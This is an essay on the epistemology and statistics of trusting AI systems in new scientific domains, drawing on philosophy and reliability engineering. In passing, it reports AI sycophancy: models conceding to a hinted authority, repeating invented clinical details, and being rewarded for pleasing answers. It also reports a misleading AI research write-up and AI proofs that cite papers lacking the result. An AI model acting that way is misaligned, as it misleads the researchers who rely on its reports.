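To assess scientific practice, Durán therefore asks whether experts helped build a system and whether it uses established knowledge. His main example is the system that the company BenevolentAI used to propose the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. It linked diseases, genes and drugs in a graph built from research papers and biomedical data. The graph supplied a reason for choosing baricitinib, since the drug was expected both to hinder the virus from entering cells and to dampen immune signalling. Durán considers this proposal better justified than the same proposal from an imaginary twin system that had only found statistical patterns. Users can look for this indicator even when a system has no track record, if the domain has well-supported theories. It helps less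 with claims about the function of Claude's DNA repeats, because nobody knows what the biological system they belong to does.

Social scrutiny means debate, replication and testing by other scientists. After the baricitinib proposal, Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against other viruses, and the proposal's supporters largely accepted the concern. Scrutiny can also reveal faults that an accuracy score would miss. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a network that rated asthmatic patients with pneumonia as low risk. The statistic was correct, but it reflected the particular care those patients received, so a doctor who sent them home because of it could have done great harm. Scrutiny takes time, and new claims have mostly not had it, though a laboratory can speed it up by publishing its data and code.

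Durán doesn't say how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. He also doesn't say what makes a feature an indicator. The natural answer is that systems with the feature have been right more often than systems without it. If so, computational reliabilism still needs track records, but they can be for checks rather than for the system itself. A biologist who has no record for Claude on viral genes may know how often findings in other areas of genetics held up after they reappeared in a second dataset. To use that record, she has to assume that the check works as well on viral genes.

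Such assumptions sometimes fail. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, although journalists reported that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgement. The mismatch shows that agreement with doctors in one country was a poor guide to agreement in another, though it doesn't prove that the program was wrong and the doctors right. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

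### Duede's argument

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that neither past success nor the usual reasons for trusting instruments or experts can justify believing that a deep-learning model (a neural network with many layers that learns from examples) is reliable. He still thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on these models, but that philosophers have yet to explain how.

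Duede calls reliance on past success alone "brute induction". The record of deep learning in general doesn't help, because nobody has counted the failed attempts. A single model's record is better documented, since developers routinely test a model on examples kept out of its training. But those examples usually come from the same source as the training data, and many different models can do equally well on them. Suppose two networks each detect 95 per cent of the pneumonia cases in one hospital's X-rays. One responds to the lungs, and the other to a mark that the hospital's scanner leaves on images of its sickest patients. They do equally well on this test, but only the first will work in another hospital. He adds that in many fields unusual cases are common when taken together, so even a large test set will omit many of them. If researchers could see what each network had learned, they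 could discard the one that relies on the scanner's mark, but opacity prevents this.

Duede's objection is convincing when a record from one set of conditions is extended to another, but less convincing about records in general. If researchers check a random sample of the claims that a system makes in actual use, they can estimate what share of the rest are true without knowing how the system works. Doctors likewise relied on general anaesthetics for more than a century without a settled account of how they cause unconsciousness. The objection is strongest in a new domain, where the only records come from elsewhere.

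Duede then divides instruments by what makes them work. Some exploit a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a charged particle passing through the gas frees an electron, which frees more electrons, until the device can detect the charge. People can rely on such an instrument without understanding it, as alchemists relied on litmus and Galileo on his lenses, because a causal process connects it to the world. Other instruments, such as simulations, carry out a mathematical procedure, and users can rely on them because they know the principles behind the procedure and when those principles apply. Duede argues that a deep-learning model fits neither description. Its output comes from a learned function rather than directly from a physical process in the thing it describes, and nobody knows what general rules the function follows, if it follows any.

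His own examples weaken this part of the argument. The alchemists had only a long series of observations that litmus changed colour in acids, which looks very much like brute induction. They could find the limits of litmus by trying it on many substances, and researchers can probe a network in the same way. The network is harder to map, since it accepts vastly more kinds of input and a tiny change in an input can alter its answer completely, but that seems to be a difference of degree. The argument also covers only the network, not the ordinary programs that an agent may run, such as one that counts repeats in a DNA sequence.

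Experts, unlike instruments, are reliable only if they have good reasons for what they claim. Duede describes a physicist who accepts a theorem on a mathematician's word. The physicist can't follow the proof but knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed the work. This trust is acceptable only because somebody has examined the proof itself. Duede argues that even if a deep-learning model has reasons for its outputs, its opacity prevents anyone from evaluating those reasons. Techniques that highlight the parts of an input to which a network responded don't help, because they only estimate how its output would change if the input changed, which is not how scientists assess a colleague's argument.

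Duede's 2022 argument fits the systems it addressed, which gave a prediction or classification without supporting reasons. Many AI research systems now supply a proof, a program or a list of sources with their claims, and other people can evaluate these whether or not they reflect what happened inside the network. A mathematician who checks an AI-generated proof has the reason for belief that Duede's chain requires. But stated reasons give little support until someone checks them, as The AI Scientist-v2's misleading write-up showed. Duede's argument therefore still applies to bare predictions, and to arguments so long that nobody reads them.

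### Rathkopf's reply

Rathkopf agrees that a record of success alone is a precarious basis for trust, but thinks that scientists already have something better. The April 2025 version of his paper introduces the term "corrosive hallucination" for the errors that threaten science. An error is corrosive if it is disruptive and also resists anticipation. A disruptive error changes what researchers conclude and is not a deliberate simplification, such as treating gas molecules as points. An error resists anticipation if researchers have no systematic way to tell where it is more or less likely to occur.

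Rathkopf accepts that generative models will always make some errors. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, so the training data can cover only a tiny part of what a model may have to describe. But he denies that the errors have to be corrosive, because researchers who know where a model tends to go wrong can correct it, reinterpret its output or avoid using it there.

Discarding any output that is too unlike the training data can remove hallucinations. Aithal and colleagues removed 95 per cent of them this way in experiments on artificial data whose rules they knew. Rathkopf objects that a discovery may be as unlike the training data as a mistake, so the filter would discard what scientists most want to find. He prefers AlphaFold's combination of physical constraints in training and confidence scores for screening the output. The constraints are valuable because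 much of the evidence for them is independent of the training data. If a predicted molecule resembles known structures and also obeys physical laws that scientists established by other measurements, two separate bodies of evidence support it.

The reply shows that users of an opaque model can have more to go on than its success rate. This reduces their need for a track record, but they still need one, because biologists had to compare many confidence scores with experiments to learn that the scores are informative. In a new domain, the theoretical constraints are more likely to remain reliable than the scores. Atoms can't overlap in any molecule, familiar or not, but a model may give high confidence scores to wrong predictions about types of molecule that weren't in its training data. Whether an error is corrosive also depends on what researchers know. A mistake that is harmless in a well-studied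 field may be corrosive in a new one, where nobody has learned when to expect it.

Language models that do research pose a further problem, because the laws of physics can't be used to rule out a bad interpretation of a historical document. Rathkopf takes no position on whether general-purpose models can become as reliable as specialised ones, but says error-reducing workflows are currently easier to build around specialised models.

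### What a novice can learn about an expert

A user of an AI system is often like a novice deciding whether to believe an expert. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

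Arguments can help a novice judge experts in two ways. The novice may be able to follow part of an argument and see that it works. If not, the novice can notice which expert answers objections more readily and treat this as a sign of competence. That sign is nearly worthless with AI, because a language model can answer any objection quickly and fluently, whether or not it is right. But following the argument itself often works better with AI than with a human expert, because users can ask the system for its code and for each step of its reasoning with almost no effort.

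Other experts' agreement supports a claim only to the extent that they would have disagreed if the first expert had been wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. Agreement between models trained on similar data is a less extreme case. But developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of another, which can bring it closer to Goldman's example.

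Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of two models endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. One endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.80/0.20 = 4, making it 80 per cent likely. If the models err independently, a second endorsement multiplies the odds by four again, making the claim about 94 per cent likely. But if the second model endorses 95 per cent of the true claims that the first endorses, and 90 per cent of the false ones, its endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06, raising the probability only from 80 to about 81 per cent. A somewhat less accurate source with independent errors can therefore give a more useful second opinion than a sibling model.

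Novices can also ask people who are qualified to judge expertise, and degrees and professional posts are partly records of such judgements. The nearest equivalents for AI are organisations that evaluate models and scientists who have examined a system's work closely. Asking either group may not be enough in a new domain. For example, evaluators who understand language models well may know little about viruses, and virologists may not know how the model tends to fail.

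A user can look for evidence of interests and biases before a system has a track record in the domain. The company that makes an AI system profits from impressive results and chooses which ones to announce. Developers also commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward pleasing answers over true ones. Such evidence mainly gives reasons for caution, because a source without obvious bias may still be incompetent.

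Goldman argues that even novices can use an expert's track record, because some claims that are hard to judge when the expert makes them become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can calculate when an eclipse will occur far in the future, but anyone can look up on the day. Similarly, only a specialist could have judged the attribution of the 1808 sketchbook until Humphries found the diary. Such successes are stronger evidence if somebody recorded the prediction in advance. An AI system in a new domain will have few of them, and a user can't learn from the other four kinds of evidence what share of the system's claims is true.

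### Trust and mere reliance

So far "trust" has meant relying on a system with good reason. Some philosophers think that science requires more. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Inkeri Koskinen starts from the widely held view that scientists who can't check one another's work have to trust one another, and that it only makes sense to trust agents who can answer for their actions. AI systems can't answer for what they do, yet scientists now depend on them in ways that nobody can fully check. She concludes that existing accounts of how scientists depend on one another don't cover research that uses opaque AI.

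Pritchard likewise thinks that a person who lets you down may have betrayed you, whereas a faulty machine has only disappointed you. But he also describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client could sensibly rely on the adviser's returns without trusting him. This suggests that audits can serve at least part of the purpose that Koskinen assigns to trust. Edouard Machery opposes Koskinen's view in *Science Without Trust*. Relatedly, Sam Baron argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that the kinds of trust that plausibly require explainability are not appropriate for AI, and that the appropriate kinds don't require it.

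Accountability matters to a biologist's *belief* mainly because it affects how people behave. Scientists who could lose their careers over invented data have a reason not to invent any, and someone who has to defend a result has a reason to check it. A language model doesn't face those consequences, so its users need other grounds for expecting care. People can still be accountable for the workflow. Anthropic's scientists can't explain why an agent noticed the repeats, but they can answer for the laboratory test and for how they reported it. But if nobody has checked a claim, people can answer only for the decision to publish it, and Koskinen's worry applies in full.

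*Why Reliabilism Is not Enough* (2020), by Andrew Smart and colleagues, is about the decision to use a model. They argue that people who adopt machine learning are usually reliabilists without saying so, and that reliability doesn't provide the moral justification some uses require. In such cases, they want human procedures around the model's outputs. For example, if a system is right 95 per cent of the time when it calls a compound harmless, a chemist may be justified in believing its verdict on a new one. Before she gives the compound to volunteers, she also needs their consent, a plan in case the system is wrong, and someone to take responsibility for any harm.

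## What statistics can extract from a short track record

A short track record proves little, even one without errors. Suppose virologists have checked 20 of Claude's claims about viral genes and found no mistakes. The observed error rate is zero, but a system that errs one time in ten would pass 20 checks about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Statistics can show which error rates such a record makes implausible, if certain assumptions hold.

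### A record without failures

Suppose each of the system's claims is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* checks find no error is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is the value of *e* that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 20 checks, the limit is 13.9 per cent. If the error rate were any higher, 20 checks would find no error less than 5 per cent of the time.

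When *e* is small, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *e* is about −*e*. Doctors know this approximation as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that surgeons learn it, because a technique that has harmed none of its first 20 patients might still harm about one in seven.

The same equation gives the number of checks needed to support a claimed error rate. Claiming a rate under 5 per cent requires 59 checks without an error, a figure Quality Digest also gives for product testing. Claiming a rate under 1 per cent requires 299. If one check finds an error, the 5 per cent claim requires 93 checks instead of 59.

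"95 per cent confidence" means that a system with an error rate above the limit would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. People often misread it as a 95 per cent probability that the error rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a distribution of how likely each possible error rate was before the checks. With a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the expected success rate after *n* successes in *n* checks is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 95.5 per cent after 20. The chance that the next *m* claims are all correct is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so after 20 successes in a row, the chance that the next 21 claims are all correct is only 50 per cent.

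*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) made a similar calculation famous among engineers. Civil aircraft were supposed to suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. The paper showed that if a program has run for a certain time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years.

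Most scientific uses of AI need far less than this. A laboratory choosing which proteins to make can tolerate a 5 per cent error rate and may be able to afford 59 checks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied ever proposing a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on how many tests somebody can pay for. They added that cheap computing had shifted the doubt to other things, such as the test oracle, which is whatever decides if an output was correct.

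In a new domain, experts often do the checking, and they may miss errors. Suppose virologists check 20 of a system's claims and find no errors. If they notice every false claim, the upper limit on the system's error rate is 13.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If they notice only 80 per cent of false claims, the limit is 17.4 per cent. If they share a mistaken assumption with the system, they will miss every error that follows from it, however many claims they check.

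A short record can justify a small amount of reliance. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a new type of aircraft needs only enough evidence at certification to cover the first six months of a small fleet, not its whole working life. Those months then supply evidence for the next six. With the uniform prior, 20 clean checks give a 91 per cent chance that the next two claims are both correct, and 59 clean checks give the same chance for the next six. A laboratory could extend its reliance at about this pace, as long as somebody keeps checking the claims it relies on.

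### Starting from a defensible belief

Under a uniform prior, an error rate of 90 per cent is as likely as one of 2 per cent, which hardly anyone believes about a system they have chosen to test. But any more precise prior is hard to defend, and with so few data the result depends heavily on the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of the same research on software, requires the assessor to state only the beliefs she can defend. She then calculates how confident she can be under the least favourable prior that fits them.

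Suppose a biologist wants to be 95 per cent confident that a system's error rate is no more than 10 per cent, and can defend only the belief that the rate has a 90 per cent chance of being at most 2 per cent. The least favourable prior consistent with that belief puts 90 per cent of the probability at an error rate of exactly 2 per cent and the other 10 per cent just above an error rate of 10 per cent. Each clean check then multiplies the odds in the system's favour by 0.98/0.90, so nine clean checks raise them from 9 to 1 to more than the required 19 to 1. If she gives the system only an even chance of meeting the 2 per cent target, she needs 35 clean checks, and if she gives it one chance in ten, she needs 61. Without a prior, she would need 29.

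The standard method requires a self-driving car to drive 275 million miles without a death before anyone can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. The conservative method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) also takes into account the assessor's prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. It requires 69 million miles if that confidence is 90 per cent and 476 million if it is 10 per cent.

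The method is only as reliable as the argument for the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking how many similar systems, tested in a similar way, turned out to be as good as hoped. By the formula for a uniform prior, 90 per cent confidence would require eight comparable systems that all turned out well, since 9/10 = (8 + 1)/(8 + 2). I doubt that many AI systems in a new scientific field have eight such predecessors.

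The least favourable prior also changes with the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior can be cautious for one question but not another. Zhao and colleagues warn that anyone who reuses such a prior for a different question will err towards optimism.

### Borrowing a record from another field

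A system with few checked claims in a new field may have many in an old one. Suppose 190 of its 200 checked claims in the old field were correct, but only 8 of 10 in the new one. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, lets a user count the old record at a chosen weight between 0 and 1. *From priors to performance* (2026), a review of such methods, explains that a weight *a* on *n* old cases makes them worth about *a* × *n* new ones. At a weight of one tenth, the 200 old claims count as 20, of which 19 were correct.

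With a uniform prior, the expected success rate in the new field is the number of correct claims plus one, divided by the total number of claims plus two.

| Weight on the old record | Old claims added | Expected success rate in the new field | Chance of 8 correct out of 10, predicted in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 9/12 = 75% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 19 correct, 1 wrong | 28/32 = 87.5% | 15.0% |
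| 1 | 190 correct, 10 wrong | 199/212 = 93.9% | 8.6% |

The choice of weight changes the answer by almost 19 percentage points, and the data provide little evidence about which weight is right. The last column shows how probable the new result was under each weight before it was observed. That probability is about the same whether the old record is ignored or counted in full, and a weight of one tenth raises it, but to less than double.

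More data would be of limited help in setting the weight on the old record. Statisticians can give the weight its own prior and let the data update it. But *ANPP* (2024) reports that as the data accumulate, any real discrepancy between the old and new records drives the weight to zero. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that the weight doesn't reach one even when the records agree perfectly. In that paper's example, a drug trial with 302 earlier patients, the new results matched the old ones closely enough to allow almost as much borrowing as the method permits, but the method still discounted the old trial.

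The weight therefore has to rest on an argument about how similar the two fields are, which is the generality problem in quantitative form. If Claude counts DNA repeats by running the same program in both fields, a high weight is reasonable because the likely errors are the same. If it infers what an enzyme does from papers about related enzymes, and the new field has few such papers, the old record should count for little. Littlewood and Strigini wanted to measure the similarity between software projects for this purpose, but concluded that no convincing measure existed.

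A longer record in the old field doesn't correct for a difference between the fields. If the old and new success rates differ by ten percentage points, an estimate based on the old record alone will be off by ten points whether that record contains 200 claims or 20,000. If the true rate in the new field is 85 per cent, about 13 random checks there give an estimate with the same typical error. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives a general cap on how many new cases an old source can stand in for, however large that source is. The cap falls as the difference between the two sources grows.

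### What breaks the sums

All these calculations assume that the checked claims are independent random draws from the claims a user wants to rely on. Real track records often violate this assumption, usually in ways that make a system look better than it is.

The most common mistake is to check only the claims that look good. Suppose 70 per cent of a system's claims are true, but 95 per cent of the claims an expert finds plausible are true. If she checks 20 plausible claims, she has a 36 per cent chance of finding no errors, compared with less than one in a thousand if she checks 20 random claims. Her clean record is fair evidence about claims she finds plausible, but not about the surprising ones, which are usually the reason for using the system. Choosing a system because it has the best record can mislead in a similar way. If ten systems each have an error rate of 20 per cent and each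 faces ten checks, there is a 68 per cent chance that at least one will have a perfect record.

Errors also come in clusters. An AI research report may contain ten claims that all depend on one dataset, so a mistake in loading the data can make all ten wrong. Let ρ be the correlation between the correctness of two claims in the same report. It is 0 if they are independent, and 1 if the claims in each report are either all correct or all wrong. With *m* claims in each report, the variance of the observed success rate is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent claims. A sample of *n* claims therefore has an effective sample size of *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent claims that would estimate the success rate equally precisely.

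If 100 claims come from ten reports of ten claims each, and the correlation ρ between errors in the same report is 0.3, the effective sample size is 100/3.7, or about 27. If no check finds an error, the upper limit on the error rate is then roughly 10.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for 100 independent claims. At a correlation of 1, the effective sample size is ten, one for each report. A record with no errors can't show whether errors cluster, so the correlation has to be estimated from other reports in which some claims failed. Anyone who audits single statements from long reports, as experts did for the AI research system Kosmos, faces this problem.

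One remedy is to treat the whole report as the unit of analysis. *AgentS4D* (2026), which tests the safety of AI agents, derives many test cases from each of 76 source tasks. It calculates margins of error by drawing 76 tasks at random 5,000 times, allowing repeats and keeping all the cases from a task together. With a fixed budget, an auditor usually learns more by checking two claims in each of 50 reports than by checking ten claims in each of 10 reports.

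Even slight doubt that test results are independent can limit what a clean record proves. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who sees a 5 per cent chance that successes cluster. As a program passes more tests, her conservative confidence in it rises at first, then peaks and falls towards zero. A very long run without failures is also what one would see if the tests were too easy or the oracle missed the errors. If a system's claims are either all correct or all wrong, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they are wrong, the system has a 70 per cent chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten thousand.

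A track record may not carry over to a new version, because an update that repairs one fault can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles an assessor would need after an update to a self-driving car with a record of 69 million miles without a death. If she is certain that the new version is no worse, she needs none. If she is 99 per cent sure, she needs about 19 million, and if she is 80 per cent sure, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million needed for the old version because she had a strong independent reason to think the old version safe, whereas for the new one she has only her belief that it is no worse than the old. A laboratory whose AI supplier changes the model every few months should record which version made each claim and recheck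 a random sample after each change.

Distribution shift similarly weakens a track record, even when the system stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the habit of either reusing an old record in full or discarding it. In their example, a car has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer, when hazardous situations are rarer. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because her starting beliefs limit her final confidence. A scientist who moves an AI system to a new field can seldom be even that confident that the new field is no harder, since a less studied field is more likely to be harder than easier.

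If a new domain differs from the old one only in its mix of claims, a user can correct for the difference. Suppose a system is right about 98 per cent of its claims about where sequences lie and 60 per cent of its claims about what they do. If its record has nine claims about location for every one about function, its success rate is 94 per cent. In a field where four claims in five are about function, the expected rate is 68 per cent. The correction works only if the rate for each type of claim stays the same and somebody recorded the types. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records which don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

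### How many accepted claims are true

Everything so far applies to both a generator and a workflow. Someone who has tested a generator and a check separately can calculate how reliable they are together. If *p* is the generator's base rate of true claims, and the check passes a share *s* of true claims and *f* of false ones, the share of accepted claims that are true is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

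Suppose a check passes 80 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposed claims are true, it passes 80 true claims and 45 false ones, so 64 per cent of the accepted claims are true. If only 10 of the 1,000 are true, it passes 8 true claims and about 50 false ones, and the share falls to about 14 per cent. This matters in a new domain, where an AI system can easily propose thousands of hypotheses and nobody knows how many are true.

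A pass from this check multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.80/0.05 = 16. If one claim in a hundred is true, the odds start at 1 to 99, and only 72 per cent of the claims that pass both this check and a second one of the same quality, with unrelated errors, will be true. To reach 95 per cent with a single check, that check could pass no more than about one false claim in 2,350. Showing that its false-pass rate is that low would take about 7,000 known false claims, none of which passed. Improving the generator, or asking it fewer and better questions, may well take less work.

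The base rate is usually unknown, but users can estimate it from the share of claims that pass. That share, *q*, equals *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). If 12.5 per cent of claims pass the check above, the base rate is 10 per cent. If 5.75 per cent pass, it is 1 per cent. The estimate is unreliable when the base rate is low, because a false-pass rate of 5.75 per cent instead of 5 would produce the second result even if no claims were true.

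### Correcting many machine judgements with a few expert ones

Experts can check only a small part of what an AI system produces, but another model can grade all of it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine the two. The user takes the model's average grade over all the output, then subtracts the model's average error on a random sample that experts have also graded.

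Suppose a system has made 10,000 claims and a grader approves 90 per cent of them. Experts check a random 200. The grader had approved 176 of these, but the experts accept only 170, because they reject eight that it approved and accept two that it rejected. The grader's approval rate in the sample is therefore three percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 claims is 87 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 84 to 90. The experts' verdicts alone would give an estimate of 85 per cent and an interval from about 80 to 90. Without the grader, the experts would have to check about 500 claims to get an interval as narrow as the first.

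The method makes no assumptions about the grader, which can be a black box with any bias. The interval is valid however bad the grader is, and a better grader makes it narrower. With a very bad grader, though, the original method could be less precise than using the experts' verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the grader's judgements. If those judgements are useless, the method can reduce to ordinary statistics.

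The guarantee holds only if the experts check a random sample from the same collection as the other claims. If they choose the claims that are easiest to check, the correction applies only to easy claims. The usual formula also needs a reasonably large sample. If experts check 20 claims and agree with the grader on all of them, the formula gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point. But by the zero-failure bound, the experts and the grader could still disagree on as many as 13.9 per cent of the remaining claims. The result is also an average over the collection, so a biologist can't use it to determine whether a particular claim is true.

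### Filtering claims with a guarantee

Conformal prediction comes closer to what the user wants, because it can be used to choose which claims in an answer to keep. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to text from language models. A program splits an answer into single claims and gives each a confidence score. The user deletes every claim below a threshold, which is calculated from a calibration set of answers where someone has already established which claims are true.

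For each calibration answer, the user finds the lowest threshold at which every claim the filter keeps is true. Suppose there are 19 calibration answers and the user adopts the highest of their thresholds. If a new answer comes from the same source, its lowest safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. The filter therefore leaves an answer free of false claims at least 95 per cent of the time. With fewer than 19 calibration answers, the method can guarantee 95 per cent only by deleting every claim, and a 99 per cent guarantee requires at least 99 answers.

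The conformal guarantee needs only 19 answers, while a claim of under 5 per cent error took 59 checks, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. With 19 answers, there is about a one in seven chance that the threshold she actually got protects fewer than 90 per cent of future answers. If she takes the highest threshold from 59 answers instead, she can be 95 per cent confident that it protects at least 95 per cent of them, by the same calculation as the zero-failure bound.

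The guarantee doesn't cover how much of an answer survives the filter. An empty answer contains no false claims, so a system with uninformative confidence scores can satisfy the guarantee by having nearly everything it wrote deleted. Deleting one step of an argument may also leave the next without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to chains of reasoning.

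*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as correct if a reference text supports it, which doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. A second language model may judge whether the text supports the claim. This works for questions about established facts. A discovery has no reference text to support it, so someone has to check the calibration claims by experiment or some other independent means.

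The guarantee depends on new answers resembling the calibration answers as closely as if someone had shuffled them together. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that a drastic change in the questions can invalidate the guarantee, and that even without such a change the filter may do much worse in a single field than on average. If nine answers in ten are about chemistry and one is about virology, a filter could meet a 90 per cent guarantee by being right about every chemistry answer and wrong about every virology answer. A virologist who wants a 95 per cent guarantee for her own field needs at least 19 calibration answers from it.

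## Tests on questions whose answers are already known

All these statistical methods need claims that someone has already judged true or false. A new domain has few such claims, but researchers can create more by testing a system on questions whose answers they know but the system doesn't. They might give it research problems with hidden answers, plant an error in sound data, give it a dataset whose main finding it can't have read, or ask it to predict the result of an experiment. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, because each requires a different ability.

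### Problems with hidden answers

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted a first set of ten questions and kept the answers encrypted for a short time, as an informal experiment that nobody graded. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on a second set of ten problems, gave each system 24 hours without human help, and had about 30 mathematicians grade the proofs without knowing which system wrote them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that needed no more than minor revisions.

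The third set followed in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and that ProofCouncil, a program that uses Astra and several other models, solved nine. If we treat the problems as a random sample, nine out of ten is compatible with a long-run success rate from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent, and seven out of ten with one from 35 to 93 per cent. The test therefore can't establish that ProofCouncil is better than Astra alone.

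Wrong answers lost points in the third set, which gave systems a reason to leave problems unanswered. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and solved three of the other five. It solved 30 per cent of all the problems, but 60 per cent of the proofs it submitted were correct. Someone deciding whether to believe a submitted proof needs the second figure, but it rests on only five proofs.

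The choice of problems also affects what a score means. Before the second test, the contributors tried their problems on several models and dropped two because the answers followed quickly from existing papers. The models solved none of the remaining ten, so these were probably harder for AI than randomly selected unpublished problems. But each had a known proof of at most eight pages, and many problems that mathematicians want to solve may have no short proof.

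The referees noticed that AI proofs often covered the routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes by citing papers that didn't contain the result. A non-expert who checks the easy steps would find nothing wrong with such a proof.

### Planted errors and sound controls

Scientists also ask AI systems to check their data, and a planted error tests whether a system notices that something is wrong. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, used a student synthesis of adipic acid for which she had worked out the correct results. She prepared five faulty versions:

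- a product mass greater than the reaction could yield
- the wrong melting point for a supposedly pure product
- an infrared signal assigned to the wrong bond
- too little hydrogen peroxide for the amount of product
- 2.75 litres of the starting material, cyclohexene, instead of 2.75 millilitres

In July 2026 she gave ChatGPT each version and the sound original in separate conversations, asking for the yield and a brief evaluation. It found three of the five errors. When she then wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what, it found the other two. She then asked for a line-by-line check, and it identified all five.

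The version with litres shows why finding an error and correcting it need separate scores. ChatGPT at first did not flag the absurd volume, treated the peroxide as the limiting reagent, and reported a yield of 51.2 per cent. When challenged, it identified the wrong unit but kept the same yield, although the correct figure was about 55.5 per cent.

Finding all five errors would mean little without the sound case, because a system that objected to everything would get the same score. In all six conversations, ChatGPT began its reply to the challenge by conceding that the assistant might be right. In the sound case it kept its correct calculation but raised speculative doubts, and it later called the melting point "almost too good". If a system doubts sound data as often as faulty data, a user can't use its doubts to distinguish between them.

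A pilot this small is very little evidence of how often ChatGPT misses errors or raises false alarms. Finding three errors out of five is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Even if we count the sound case as a success, the zero-failure formula puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent. Lavinda ran each version only once, graded the replies herself knowing which version was which, and, in three of the faulty versions, changed more than one fact. Her challenge also combined a hint from an authority with a request to look again, so she can't tell which helped.

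She also describes a much larger study in which Omar and colleagues added one invented detail to each of a set of clinical cases and collected 5,400 outputs from six models. Under ordinary instructions, the models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50 to 82.7 per cent of outputs.

A test needs false claims as well as true ones. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management articles was true. They tested GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025, both old by late 2026. GPT-5 mini matched the published findings 80 per cent of the time overall, but only 16.4 per cent of the time when the original article had not supported the hypothesis.

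The two figures together imply that the studies had supported at least 76 per cent of the hypotheses. If the share had been lower, even a perfect score on the supported hypotheses couldn't have raised the total to 80 per cent. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76 per cent. Cicek and colleagues adjust for chance as if a guesser would be right half the time, which seems too generous to the model.

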